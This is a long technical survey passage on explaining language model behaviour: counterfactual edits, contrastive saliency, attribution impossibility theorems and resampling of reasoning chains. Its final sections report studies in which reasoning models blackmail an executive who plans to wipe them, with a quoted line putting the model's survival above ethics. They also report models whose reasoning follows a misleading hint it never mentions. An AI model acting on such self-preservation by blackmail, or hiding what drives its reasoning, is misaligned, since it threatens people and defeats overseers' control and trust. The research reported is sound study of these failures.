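Goethals and colleagues looked for the causes of toxic text in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, a smaller open model. They took 1,000 prompts, most of which never produced toxic output, and examined those that produced it most often. One begins "Under Bannon, Breitbart published a call to" and continues with a quotation about hoisting the Confederate flag "high" and flying it "with pride". Llama's continuation was toxic in 9 of 100 runs and OLMo's in 6, both above the threshold of 5. Each row below is a separate explanation.

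| Llama: masked word | Toxic outputs | OLMo: masked word | Toxic outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under | 0 of 100 | call | 0 of 100 |
| Bannon | 0 of 100 | Confederate | 0 of 100 |
| call | 1 of 100 | Breitbart | 1 of 100 |
| published | 2 of 100 | flag | 1 of 100 |
| high | 2 of 100 | high | 1 of 100 |

Some of these differences could be due to chance. If Llama's true rate were 9% and masking had no effect, 100 runs would include two or fewer toxic texts 0.5% of the time. But Goethals and colleagues chose prompts with high counts, so the true rate may be lower. If it were 5%, two or fewer would occur by chance 12% of the time, which is about two of the prompt's 17 words. The zeros would still be unlikely at that rate.

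Masking "Under" prevents toxic output, which is surprising because the word isn't offensive. A prompt that begins with underscores may look like a form or a quiz and lead to another kind of text, which is the problem of unfamiliar inputs again. Replacing "Under" with "During the time of" would better test whether the word itself matters.

Goethals and colleagues did test natural replacements in a study of political leaning. They generated news stories from headlines, used a classifier to find the right-leaning ones, and collected the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to their frequency in the headlines. They then selected the 100 headlines with the most of these words from a set they hadn't yet analysed. OLMo wrote right-leaning stories from these headlines 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the words with synonyms, such as "legal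 case" for "lawsuit", reduced the rate to 31.4%.

The words therefore help to predict which new prompts will produce the property. It's less certain that replacing those particular words caused the whole reduction, because Goethals and colleagues did not try synonyms for other words in the same headlines. They made that comparison in a third study, on negative sentiment in stories. The average score fell from 0.39 to 0.28 when they paraphrased the sentences in the explanations, and to 0.31 when they paraphrased random ones. Most of the reduction came from paraphrasing any sentence at all, although the random choice included a sentence from the explanation in about a third of cases.

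Masking each word of the Breitbart prompt once and generating 100 outputs each time requires 1,800 texts, including those for the original prompt. A tool such as Sequence Salience could rank the prompt's words much faster for a single toxic output, but it would explain only that output, whereas Goethals and colleagues want to know what makes toxic outputs more frequent. Their method also fails when a model shows a property regardless of the prompt, since no edit then makes a difference. If the search finds nothing, the cause may be in the model's training.

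### Why several edits can be valid

The five explanations for Llama are compatible. The output may depend on a combination of a political figure, a publication and a call to action, so that removing any part of it prevents toxic text. The review classifier similarly required both "great" and "superb".

Free rewriting allows many more valid edits. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with those people had made to reverse the sentiment of 76 film reviews. Both sets of edits flipped the classifier's label and were similar in size (0.15 for people and 0.18 for MiCE), but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. People were trying to change the review's meaning, while MiCE only had to change the prediction, so the difference may show what the classifier relies on that readers don't.

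Which valid edit a program returns also depends on how it searches. MiCE stops after it finds a successful edit, and because the editor samples its replacements at random, another run could find a different one. A successful edit shows that one change is enough to alter the output, but the model may also have relied on other parts of the input, and edits the program didn't find might work too.

Which edit is useful depends on the user. A prompt writer needs an edit that changes the output but keeps the prompt's meaning, while an auditor checking for discrimination needs to know whether changing only a person's gender or origin can change the output. A single explanation could easily omit that edit, so the auditor should test it directly.

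### Asking a model to edit its own input

A simpler approach is to ask a model what change would have altered its answer. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested this on six datasets, using seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, rewrote the question so that its answer would become a given target, and answered the new version.

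In one example, Llama 3.1 70B solved a problem in which someone puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds another 2 pounds of jelly beans and then doubles the total. The answer is 16 pounds. When asked to change the problem so that its answer would be 25, the model replaced the first 2 pounds with 3. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, but the model answered 26. Starting with 3.5 pounds would have given 25.

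Most models reached the target less than 10% of the time on these school mathematics problems, but they usually succeeded on easier tasks, such as judging sentiment. Poor arithmetic may explain part of the failure in mathematics, since the researchers asked for the answer without any working. A model could identify which number to change and still miscalculate.

The result also depended on whether the earlier conversation was still in the model's context. When predicting from a description whether a person earned over $50,000, Llama 3.3 70B gave the target answer for 67% of its edited descriptions in a new conversation and 99% in the original one. The original conversation contains the request for the target answer, so the model may just be repeating that answer. Checking a model's counterfactual in the conversation where it was written could therefore falsely confirm that the edit works.

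### Counterfactual chains and causal graphs

In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) also let a model write its own edits, but check each one before using it. They aim to describe how a model classifies texts in general, by mapping which concepts affect one another and the prediction.

The target model first labels a set of texts and proposes concepts that separate the labels. It then marks which labels each concept supports in each text. In a medical task, "headache" might support both migraine and sinusitis. The original texts contain too few combinations of concepts, so the model writes counterfactuals in a chain, each starting from the last accepted text. A chain has 11 steps, and at each step the model tries to change every concept in turn.

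Take the text "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light." To weaken sensitivity to light as a sign of migraine, the model might write "I feel a strong headache since this morning." The program accepts an edit only if it passes two tests:

- The intended concept must have changed in the intended direction.
- At most one or two other concepts may have changed, depending on the setting.

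If an edit fails, the model gets feedback and up to five more attempts. This limits edits that change several things at once, but only for concepts on the list. The example also adds when the headache began, which the program would detect only if time of onset were on the list. The same model writes and checks the edits, so it may miss unintended changes in its own edits.

A standard algorithm for inferring causes from data then builds a causal graph from the accepted texts. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues applied the method to Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b. The models used similar concepts on synthetic patient descriptions but different ones on natural texts. Nobody knows the true graph for such a model, so the researchers tested how well the inferred graph's direct causes predicted each concept and the model's prediction. These direct causes were better predictors than other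 sets of concepts.

Good prediction is weaker evidence than an intervention inside the model. The method assumes that the text affects the label only through the listed concepts. The model names these concepts in a separate step after choosing the label, so it may give reasons that fit the label but that it didn't use. Even an accepted edit can't show that the model represented the concept internally, because editing a text changes everything the model reads. AlterRep tests for internal representation by editing the model's vectors.

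## Contrastive saliency and prediction tests: can saliency foretell the effect of an edit?

Searching for an edit that changes the output can take hundreds of model runs, while a gradient-based saliency map takes about one. If the map could predict an edit's effect, much of the search would be unnecessary. Whether the map can predict this depends on what its scores measure and which edit the user has in mind.

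### Why "barking" and not "crying"?

A language model chooses each token from tens of thousands, and a saliency map for the chosen token mixes everything that made it likely. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) asked the narrower question of why the model wrote one word rather than another.

Their example is "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient×input usually gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction, here "from". That word calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would fit equally well. The map highlighted "dog" when Yin and Neubig compared "barking" with "crying", and "stop" when they compared it with "walking".

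The method takes the gradient of the difference between two scores:

$$g^{*}(x_i)=\nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t\mid x)-q(y_f\mid x)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the model's score for a token, such as its logit, $y_t$ is the token the model produced, and $y_f$ is the alternative, or foil. The saliency of token $i$ is the size of $g^{*}(x_i)$, or its dot product with the embedding $x_i$. The contrastive form of occlusion measures how much blanking a token reduces the difference between the two scores.

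Suppose "from" adds 3 to the logits of both "barking" and "crying", while "dog" adds 1.5 to "barking" and 0.2 to "crying". The ordinary map for "barking" ranks "from" first, with 3 against 1.5 for "dog". The contrastive map subtracts each word's contribution to "crying" from its contribution to "barking", so "from" gets 0 and "dog" gets 1.3. The difference in logits, also used in activation patching, equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two words' probabilities.

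Contrastive saliency compares two possible outputs for the same input. It identifies tokens in this sentence that favoured "barking" over "crying". A counterfactual explanation would instead be a new sentence after which GPT-2 writes "crying".

### Checking the maps against grammar

Yin and Neubig tested whether the contrast improves the maps using BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which changing one word makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself". They chose 12 of BLiMP's 67 sets, wrote rules to find the deciding word (here, "teenagers"), and recorded how high each method ranked it. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the deciding word always comes first and ½ if it always comes second.

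| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient×input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Occlusion | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The contrast helped in every case, but most gains were modest. Random scores reached 0.58 and 0.59, because the sentences are short and a guess often lands near the right word. Ordinary gradient methods did no better. In most cases the contrast helped more when the deciding word was further from the prediction, which fits the observation that ordinary maps favour the last token.

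This test assumes that the model relies on the word a grammarian would choose. If GPT-2 preferred "themselves" because of "Many", a faithful map would rank "Many" first and score lower for it. The scores therefore partly measure plausibility. Replacing "Many teenagers" with a singular noun phrase, and then changing each word separately, would show which words GPT-2 responds to.

### Guessing GPT-2's next word

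Yin and Neubig also tested whether the maps help people predict the model's choices. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the start of a sentence, two candidate words, and in most cases a map explaining GPT-2's choice. They then guessed which word GPT-2 preferred. The study used 20 pairs of easily confused words and collected 4,000 judgements. In half of the cases GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, so students couldn't succeed by always picking the correct word.

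| Explanation | Accuracy | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong | Students found it useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient×input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient×input, contrastive | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Occlusion | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Occlusion, contrastive | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Any map raised the students' accuracy by two to four percentage points, and the contrast accounted for about 1.5 of them (p = 0.05). When GPT-2 was wrong, their accuracy was close to chance with or without a map, so they seem to have relied mainly on their own sense of the right word. For occlusion, the contrast raised the share of maps that students called useful by 18 points but raised accuracy by only 1.5, so their impressions are a poor measure of how much the maps helped.

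The students predicted the model's output for the same text that the saliency map explained. Predicting the output after someone edits the text is harder, and for some popular saliency methods, researchers have proved that the scores may not help at all.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties. One is completeness, already described for integrated gradients. In its general form, the scores $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the output and its average over a baseline $\mu$:

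$$\sum_j \phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

The baseline may be a single input or a whole dataset. The other property, linearity, applies when the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, $f(x)=f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_p(x_p)$. It requires feature $j$ to get the same score as it would if $f_j$ were the entire model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

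We can show the problem by comparing three models that each have a single feature, with a baseline of 0 and an actual input of $x=1$.

| Model | Score from any complete method | Gradient at x = 1 | Output if x rises to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| min(2x, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| min(3x, 2 − x) | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |

All three models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at $x=1$. By completeness, the score is therefore 1 for each, regardless of how the function behaves between those points or just beyond $x=1$. A user who takes the positive score to mean that a higher $x$ gives a higher output would be right about only one of the models. The same problem can occur in larger models because, by linearity, the feature's score is still 1 when any of these functions is one term of a long sum.

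The main theorem generalises this. Pick a feature and two ways in which the output might respond when that feature moves within some range around its present value, such as rising and falling. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for each response there is a model that behaves that way and gives the feature exactly the same score. Suppose a user has some rule for telling the two kinds of model apart from the scores. Let $p_{\uparrow}$ be the probability of recognising a rising model that the rule can guarantee, and $p_{\downarrow}$ the same for a falling model. Then

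$$p_{\uparrow}+p_{\downarrow}\le 1$$

A coin achieves ½ and ½, so no rule can guarantee a better combination than random guessing.

The proof requires the baseline to include values outside the range of changes under study, as an all-zero or all-black input normally does. It also requires the class of possible models to be rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions like those in the table. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

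A guarantee covers the worst case, and a method could still work well on most models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages, using the functions

$$f(x)=a\,x^n-x$$

with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and $x=1$. This family is too simple for the main theorem. Yet for the baselines they consider, the sign of the score disagrees with the slope of the function between 25% and 50% of the time. Take $n=2$, $a=1$ and a baseline that is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability. The output at $x=1$ is 0 and the baseline average is 0.64, so the score is −0.64. But the slope at $x=1$ is +1, and raising $x$ raises the output. With this baseline, the signs disagree for every $a$ between 0.5 and about 2.8, which covers 31% of draws.

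The researchers trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They then changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and tested whether saliency methods could predict two things: whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

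### What the theorems leave open

The scores can still be correct about where an output came from, despite the theorems. In each of the three models, $x$ is responsible for the whole difference between 0 and 1. Bastings and Filippova's recommendation to use saliency for ranking input words therefore still holds, as long as the user doesn't treat the ranking as a prediction of what an edit will do.

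The theorems also don't cover several saliency methods, because these methods aren't complete. The plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes, as the table shows, but it can miss the effect of larger ones where the function has flattened out. Occlusion gives the exact effect of blanking one token, but not of other edits.

No one knows how often complete scores mislead people about language models. The experiments did not use text or Transformers, and trained models might be more regular than the ones in the proof. But the problem does arise with words. In the review containing "great" and "superb", integrated gradients gave the same scores for three rules that respond differently to a deletion.

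*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls it unsurprising that simple scores can't capture highly complex functions, and presents its own proof that they fail even on simple functions with one group of correlated features. This contrast seems unfair to Bilodeau and colleagues, whose counterexamples can be as simple as two straight lines. The more useful difference is that *Sum-of-Parts* proposes a remedy, scoring groups of features. In the review, "great" and "superb" would share one score.

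Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to run the model on changed inputs. If each random change has at least a one in ten chance of revealing an effect, 22 changes will reveal it at least 90% of the time, since $1-0.9^{22}\approx 0.90$. The number of runs needed grows quickly when features have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a user would need roughly 20,000 runs to find out with over 90% reliability whether small changes to ten pixels matter, even assuming that the output can't change abruptly.

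### Counterfactual simulatability

Researchers can also directly measure an explanation's counterfactual simulatability, which is how well it lets an observer predict the model's behaviour on changed inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen et al., 2023) applies this measure to explanations in ordinary language. Suppose a model labels a review as positive and explains that the reviewer praises the cast. An observer would expect the label to become less positive if that praise were changed to criticism. If it doesn't, the explanation has misled the observer, even if it sounded sensible.

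Because the test needs only an explanation that someone can read, it can compare very different kinds. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used it to compare saliency scores with models' own rationales. They took 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, some of which the passage doesn't answer. Both questions in a pair concern the same passage. The procedure has four steps:

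1. A model answers the original question.
2. The researchers obtain an explanation of that answer.
3. A judge, GPT-5-mini, predicts how the model will answer the other question, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The gain is the difference in the judge's accuracy.

For the saliency explanations, the MExGen method altered parts of the passage to find those that most influenced the answer. A template then put the result into words, for example "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the top sentence. The models wrote their own rationales either after answering or as step-by-step reasoning before answering. The table shows the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions.

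| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Sentence and its top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Sentence and word, rewritten fluently by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

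A single word did not help the judge, but a whole sentence helped considerably. Fluent rewriting removed most of the benefit, perhaps because it replaced an exact quotation with a summary. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, far more than a justification written afterwards.

Some of these gains may simply come from facts contained in the explanations. The judge prompts that Hong and Roth print include the questions, the answer and the explanation, but not the passage. A judge without the passage could take facts for the next question from a quoted sentence, and even a random sentence raised accuracy by 4.5 points for Llama. Reasoning can leak facts in the same way. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama by 24.0 points and of the other two models by 18.2 points on average, so about three quarters of its value had little to do with Llama in particular.

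The result for sentences also depended on the judge. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, the gain for Llama fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points, while the gain from step-by-step reasoning remained large at 17.9 points. When Hong and Roth trained a small model to imitate each larger one, only the step-by-step reasoning consistently helped the small model.

The comparison provides little evidence about whether saliency can predict the effect of an edit, because the follow-up is a different question and may depend on another part of the passage. A test closer to what the scores measure would keep the question, delete or alter the highlighted sentence, and ask the judge whether the answer will change. SQuAD is also a narrow setting compared with the real conversations in CHIVE, which is discussed below.

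### Asking a model for its most important words

Many businesses use models whose gradients they can't access. In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked such models which words mattered and tested whether a counterfactual improves the answer. In the direct version, GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B classifies a review and names the words that mattered most. In the counterfactual version, the model first rewrites the review with as few changes as possible so that its label flips. If the flip succeeds, the model uses both texts to name the words.

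Tan and colleagues scored the named words by masking them and asking the same model to fill the gaps so that the sentiment reversed. The decision-changing rate is the share of reviews whose new text got the opposite label. They used 100 reviews from each of three datasets.

On short Amazon reviews, the counterfactual raised this rate by at most two percentage points. On single sentences from film reviews, the gain ranged from zero to eight points, with the largest when Llama named two words and its rate rose from 82% to 90%. On full film reviews, the gains were between two and five points. A variant in which the model named words first and revised them later was less consistent, and lowered Llama's rate on Amazon reviews from 82% to 74% when it named one word.

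With 100 reviews, most of these gains amount to only a few texts. For the Amazon reviews, the counterfactual prompt also included an instruction to leave out very common words such as "the", which the direct prompt lacked.

The decision-changing rate measures how often rewriting certain positions can flip the label. This is useful to someone looking for a place to edit, but it doesn't establish what drove the original decision. In "The food is good", for example, masking "is" lets the model write "is not" and flip the label, although "is" was hardly the reason for the positive label. Tan and colleagues also left out SHAP and LIME, which they say would take 100 to 1,000 model calls per classification, so we can't tell from the study whether asking the model works as well as computing a saliency score.

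### Do saliency maps help people catch errors?

People often use a saliency map to decide whether to believe an answer, which is a different goal from predicting the model's behaviour. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) studied this with 136 participants. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, to questions about short passages. Some participants saw written explanations and others saw highlighted text. The highlights came from integrated gradients, from a form of relevance propagation adapted to Transformers, or from people who had marked the words that justified their own answers. All participants believed the highlights came from an AI.

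| Highlighting | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Integrated gradients | 81% |
| Relevance propagation | 73% |
| Human | 72% |
| Only the answer itself | 72% |

The differences are not statistically significant, and the study, with about 15 people in each group, could have detected only large ones. Participants found human highlights clearly more helpful than those from either machine method. The gap was 1.2 points on a five-point scale for integrated gradients, yet the people who saw integrated gradients judged correctly most often.

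Pafla and colleagues suspect that an unconvincing map made people read the passage more carefully. Across all groups, participants accepted 95% of the right answers but rejected only 52% of the wrong ones, and those who trusted the AI more did worse (r = −0.38). Distrust helped partly because half of the answers were wrong, so the correlation might be weaker with a more accurate model. The result is still a reason not to choose a saliency method by how much people like its maps. Pafla and colleagues advise designers to present maps as a way to explore a text, not as explanations. They add that the passages, which had at most 175 words, may have been too short for highlighting to save effort.

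### Cost and coverage

Saliency has its clearest advantages in exploration. It covers the whole input at once, and the user doesn't need to suspect any word in advance. The table compares the work required for a text of 200 tokens.

| Method | Runs of the model | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient or gradient×input, ordinary or contrastive | 1 forward, 1 backward | Every token |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward | Every token, compared with a baseline |
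| Occlusion | 201 forward | The removal of each token by itself |
| Removing every pair of tokens | 19,901 forward | Every pair |
| One chosen edit | 2 forward | That edit |

Testing one edit takes one run of the model, but the number of possible edits is enormous. Replacing each of the 200 tokens with each of 50,000 others would take ten million runs for single-token edits alone. In practice, people test the edits they think of. Someone who replaces "actress" with "actor" learns about the effect of gender in that review, but not that the classifier also responds to "7/10".

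Gradients are fast enough for some studies that would be impractical with edits. Yin and Neubig computed 800 million contrastive maps to find out which foils GPT-2 rules out using similar evidence. This took about 48 hours on eight GPUs, and they left out occlusion because it was too slow. When the right word was "he", the foils "she", "her", "herself" and "hers" fell into one group. Names and pronouns of another gender earlier in the text often had high scores, which suggested why GPT-2 sometimes writes a pronoun of the wrong gender. The maps made it possible to find this explanation without proposing it in advance, but confirming it would require swapping those names.

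Saliency still involves some choices. Contrastive maps, for example, need a foil, and if the foil is poorly chosen, the map correctly explains a contrast that is irrelevant to the user's question.

A saliency map is quick to compute, and running an edit shows for certain what that edit does, so it makes sense to use the map to choose which edits to try, as MiCE does. However, an important word with a low score, such as "great" in the review that also contains "superb", may then never be tested. Also removing a few random groups of words, as ContextCite does with sentences, would catch such cases but would require some extra runs.

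## Thought Anchors: resampling the sentences of a model's reasoning

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It can run to thousands of tokens, and each sentence becomes part of the input for everything the model writes after it. A saliency map would treat this text as fixed, but a different sentence early on might have led the model to write something else entirely. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) measures a sentence's influence by letting the model continue without it many times. The paper calls sentences with unusually large influence thought anchors.

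### Resampling from a chosen sentence

To measure the influence of sentence $S_i$, the program takes four steps:

1. Keep the text before $S_i$ and let the model write 100 continuations from there. Each begins with a new sentence $T_i$ and runs to a final answer.
2. Discard continuations in which $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$. A separate model turns sentences into vectors, and the program keeps a replacement only if its cosine similarity to $S_i$ is below 0.8, the median in the data.
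3. Generate another 100 continuations with $S_i$ left in place.
4. Compare the final answers.

If $p(a)$ is the share of continuations that reach answer $a$ with $S_i$ in place, and $p'(a)$ the share with a different sentence, the counterfactual importance of $S_i$ is the KL divergence

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=\sum_a p'(a)\,\log\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$$

Suppose the model answers "19" in 80% of continuations with the sentence and in 40% with a different one, and the rest answer "20". The importance is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. If 60 of the 100 replacements had reworded the sentence and kept the 80% rate, including them would have reduced the score to 0.07. The score is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the sentence helped or hurt.

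Bogdan and colleagues average over many runs, whereas Gumbel counterfactuals hold the random draws fixed. With 100 runs, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so small effects are hard to detect. They warn that estimates are less reliable when the filter leaves fewer than about ten continuations.

"Thought Anchors" studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The researchers tested the model on 1,000 problems from the MATH dataset, chose ten that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. These 20 chains of thought averaged 144 sentences. Problems with uncertain answers suit the method, because a sentence can hardly change an answer that the model always gives. But the results may not apply to easier problems.

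### Plans matter more than arithmetic

When Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer at once, as earlier studies had done, calculations changed the answers most. When they resampled instead, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those where the model backtracked from an earlier step, had more influence than calculations or recalled facts. Once the model has chosen a plan, the arithmetic may follow almost automatically, so replacing one line of it makes little difference. Interrupting the model before it carries out the plan hides the plan's influence. R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed the same pattern on the same problems.

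The continuations can also show how one sentence affects a later one. The program compares how often the later sentence, or one like it, appears with $S_i$ and with a different sentence in its place. In one problem, the model had to work out how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. After finding a difference of 89, the model wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence raised by 0.32 the probability that the model would go through its steps again. An earlier line adding up all the 4s lowered the probability of a later recount by 0.22.

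### Receiver heads and blocked attention

The second method looks for attention heads that focus on a few sentences. For each head, the program averages the attention weights for each pair of sentences at least four apart, then computes how much attention each sentence receives from later ones. It ranks the heads by the kurtosis of these scores, which is high when a few sentences score far above the rest. Bogdan and colleagues call the top-ranked heads receiver heads.

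The top 16 receiver heads tended to attend most to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, but the figure for randomly chosen heads was also fairly high, at 0.45. To test whether receiver heads affect accuracy, the researchers disabled 512 of the model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy on 32 problems fell from 64% to 28% when they disabled receiver heads and to 37% when they disabled other heads from the same layers. Disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than others, though disabling about a quarter of the heads is a crude test.

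The third method prevents all later tokens from attending to a chosen sentence, in every head and layer. It keeps the text fixed and measures how much the model's predictions for each later sentence change. This targets direct links between sentences, whereas resampling also includes effects that pass through newly written text. But the model was not trained with attention blocked in this way.

The table shows how well the three methods agree, using the average Spearman correlation within a text.

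| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 |
| Receiver heads and blocked attention | 0.19 |
| Blocked attention and resampling | 0.20 |
| Blocked attention and resampling, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |

Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement substantial, since the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. The correlations were positive in nearly every text, but they are too low for one method to replace another in finding the important sentences of a single text. The methods agree more closely on which types of sentence are important. Plans and expressions of doubt rank high with both receiver heads and resampling. Sentences that check earlier work are an exception, because they receive much attention but have little influence on the final answer.

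### A worked problem in the interface

Bogdan and colleagues published an interactive display of their results. Each node is a sentence, and larger nodes mark more important sentences. Dashed lines connect sentences that affect each other, whereas BertViz draws lines between tokens. Users can hover over a node to compare alternative continuations.

One of the problems asks how many binary digits, or bits, the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four bits, which suggests 20. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero, so the right answer is 19. A user can follow the model's reasoning from sentence to sentence:

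1. By sentence 11, the model has multiplied five digits by four and arrived at 20 bits. The share of continuations with the right answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12.
2. In sentence 13, the model suggests converting the number to decimal first. The share of right answers rises sharply, and this sentence has the highest importance in the text.
3. Five alternatives to sentence 13 show what else the model might have written. Three led to a wrong answer, including one that wrote the first digit as 0110 and so had the decisive clue in view. One of the two that succeeded also proposed converting to decimal.
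4. After sentence 13, the model calculates that the number is 419,430. This lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so the model concludes in sentence 41 that it needs 19 bits.
5. The model notices the conflict with its earlier answer, repeats the calculation, and suggests in sentence 66 that leading zeros don't count.

Interrupting the model's reasoning to ask for an answer did not reveal the role of sentence 13. A saliency map for the final "19" might well highlight sentence 41 instead, where that number first appears as the answer. That would help trace where the number came from but wouldn't explain why the model abandoned 20.

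Blocking attention to a sentence also shows which later steps it affects. Sentence 12, which expresses doubt about the first answer, affected both the sentence that gives the conflicting result and the explanation in sentence 66. The decimal value in sentence 32 affected the decision to check it and the later confirmation.

### When the model writes the same idea again

A classifier only reads its text, so if someone deletes "great" from a film review, the word stays deleted, but a reasoning model writes the rest of its text, so a deleted idea can return later. If the model had not proposed the decimal conversion in sentence 13, it might have done so in sentence 20 and still answered "19". A low importance score can therefore mean either that a sentence doesn't matter or that the model keeps returning to the idea in it. Deleting the sentence and keeping the later text would not solve this,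 since the later text may already contain the idea or its results.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem by removing an idea repeatedly. After each resampling, the program finds the new sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the two are similar enough, it resamples again from that point. The number of rounds before the idea disappears is the sentence's resilience. A stricter measure of importance uses only continuations in which nothing similar to the sentence appears anywhere.

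Macar and colleagues applied this to a fictional scenario in which a model handles a company's email. The model learns that an executive plans to wipe it that afternoon and is having an affair. They took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1, and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

Sentences that gave self-preservation as a reason, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations," disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other type. They scored only 0.001 to 0.003 for importance on the stricter measure. For two equally likely outcomes, a score of 0.002 corresponds to a shift of about 3 percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence, a difference that mostly didn't show up in the original measure.

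The result for plans partly follows from how the measure works, since a text that never mentions anything like a plan to threaten the executive will rarely end in a threat. The result for self-preservation is more informative, but it concerns only the text the model wrote. The prompt still describes the planned wipe, so a tendency to avoid being wiped could affect the model's behaviour even if it writes nothing about survival. Macar and colleagues call their findings suggestive and acknowledge that a model's internal states may differ from its text.

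### Handwritten and sampled edits

A researcher can also insert a sentence, for example one expressing doubt about the blackmail. Macar and colleagues compared handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other texts with sentences the model produced at that point. They obtained the model's own sentences by sampling many possible next sentences and keeping those with the intended meaning. The table shows how often an insertion had no immediate effect on the reasoning.

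| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 24.2% |
| The same model in another context | 27.6% | 22.5% |
| Sampled at that point | 11.4% | 32.3% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten and borrowed sentences hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail, while some sampled sentences eliminated it. Someone testing only handwritten edits could have concluded that the reasoning had little effect on the decision. But sampled edits are not always stronger. On MATH problems, they were the most likely to have no immediate effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. Sampled edits are still less likely to insert text the model would never write.

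### Influences that the model doesn't mention

Resampling can also trace an influence that the reasoning never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They chose 40 questions where the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they took a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, inserted the first few sentences of that reasoning, and sampled 100 continuations from the model.

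As Macar and colleagues inserted more sentences, the model gave the hinted answer more often, and the increase was usually gradual. The experiment resembles causal mediation analysis, with the written reasoning as the mediator. They conclude that the hint biases many small steps. The gradual increase is weak evidence by itself, because they had chosen texts that ended in the hinted answer. Reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint might produce a similar curve. They also found that "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint, which suggests that hints discourage it from reconsidering.

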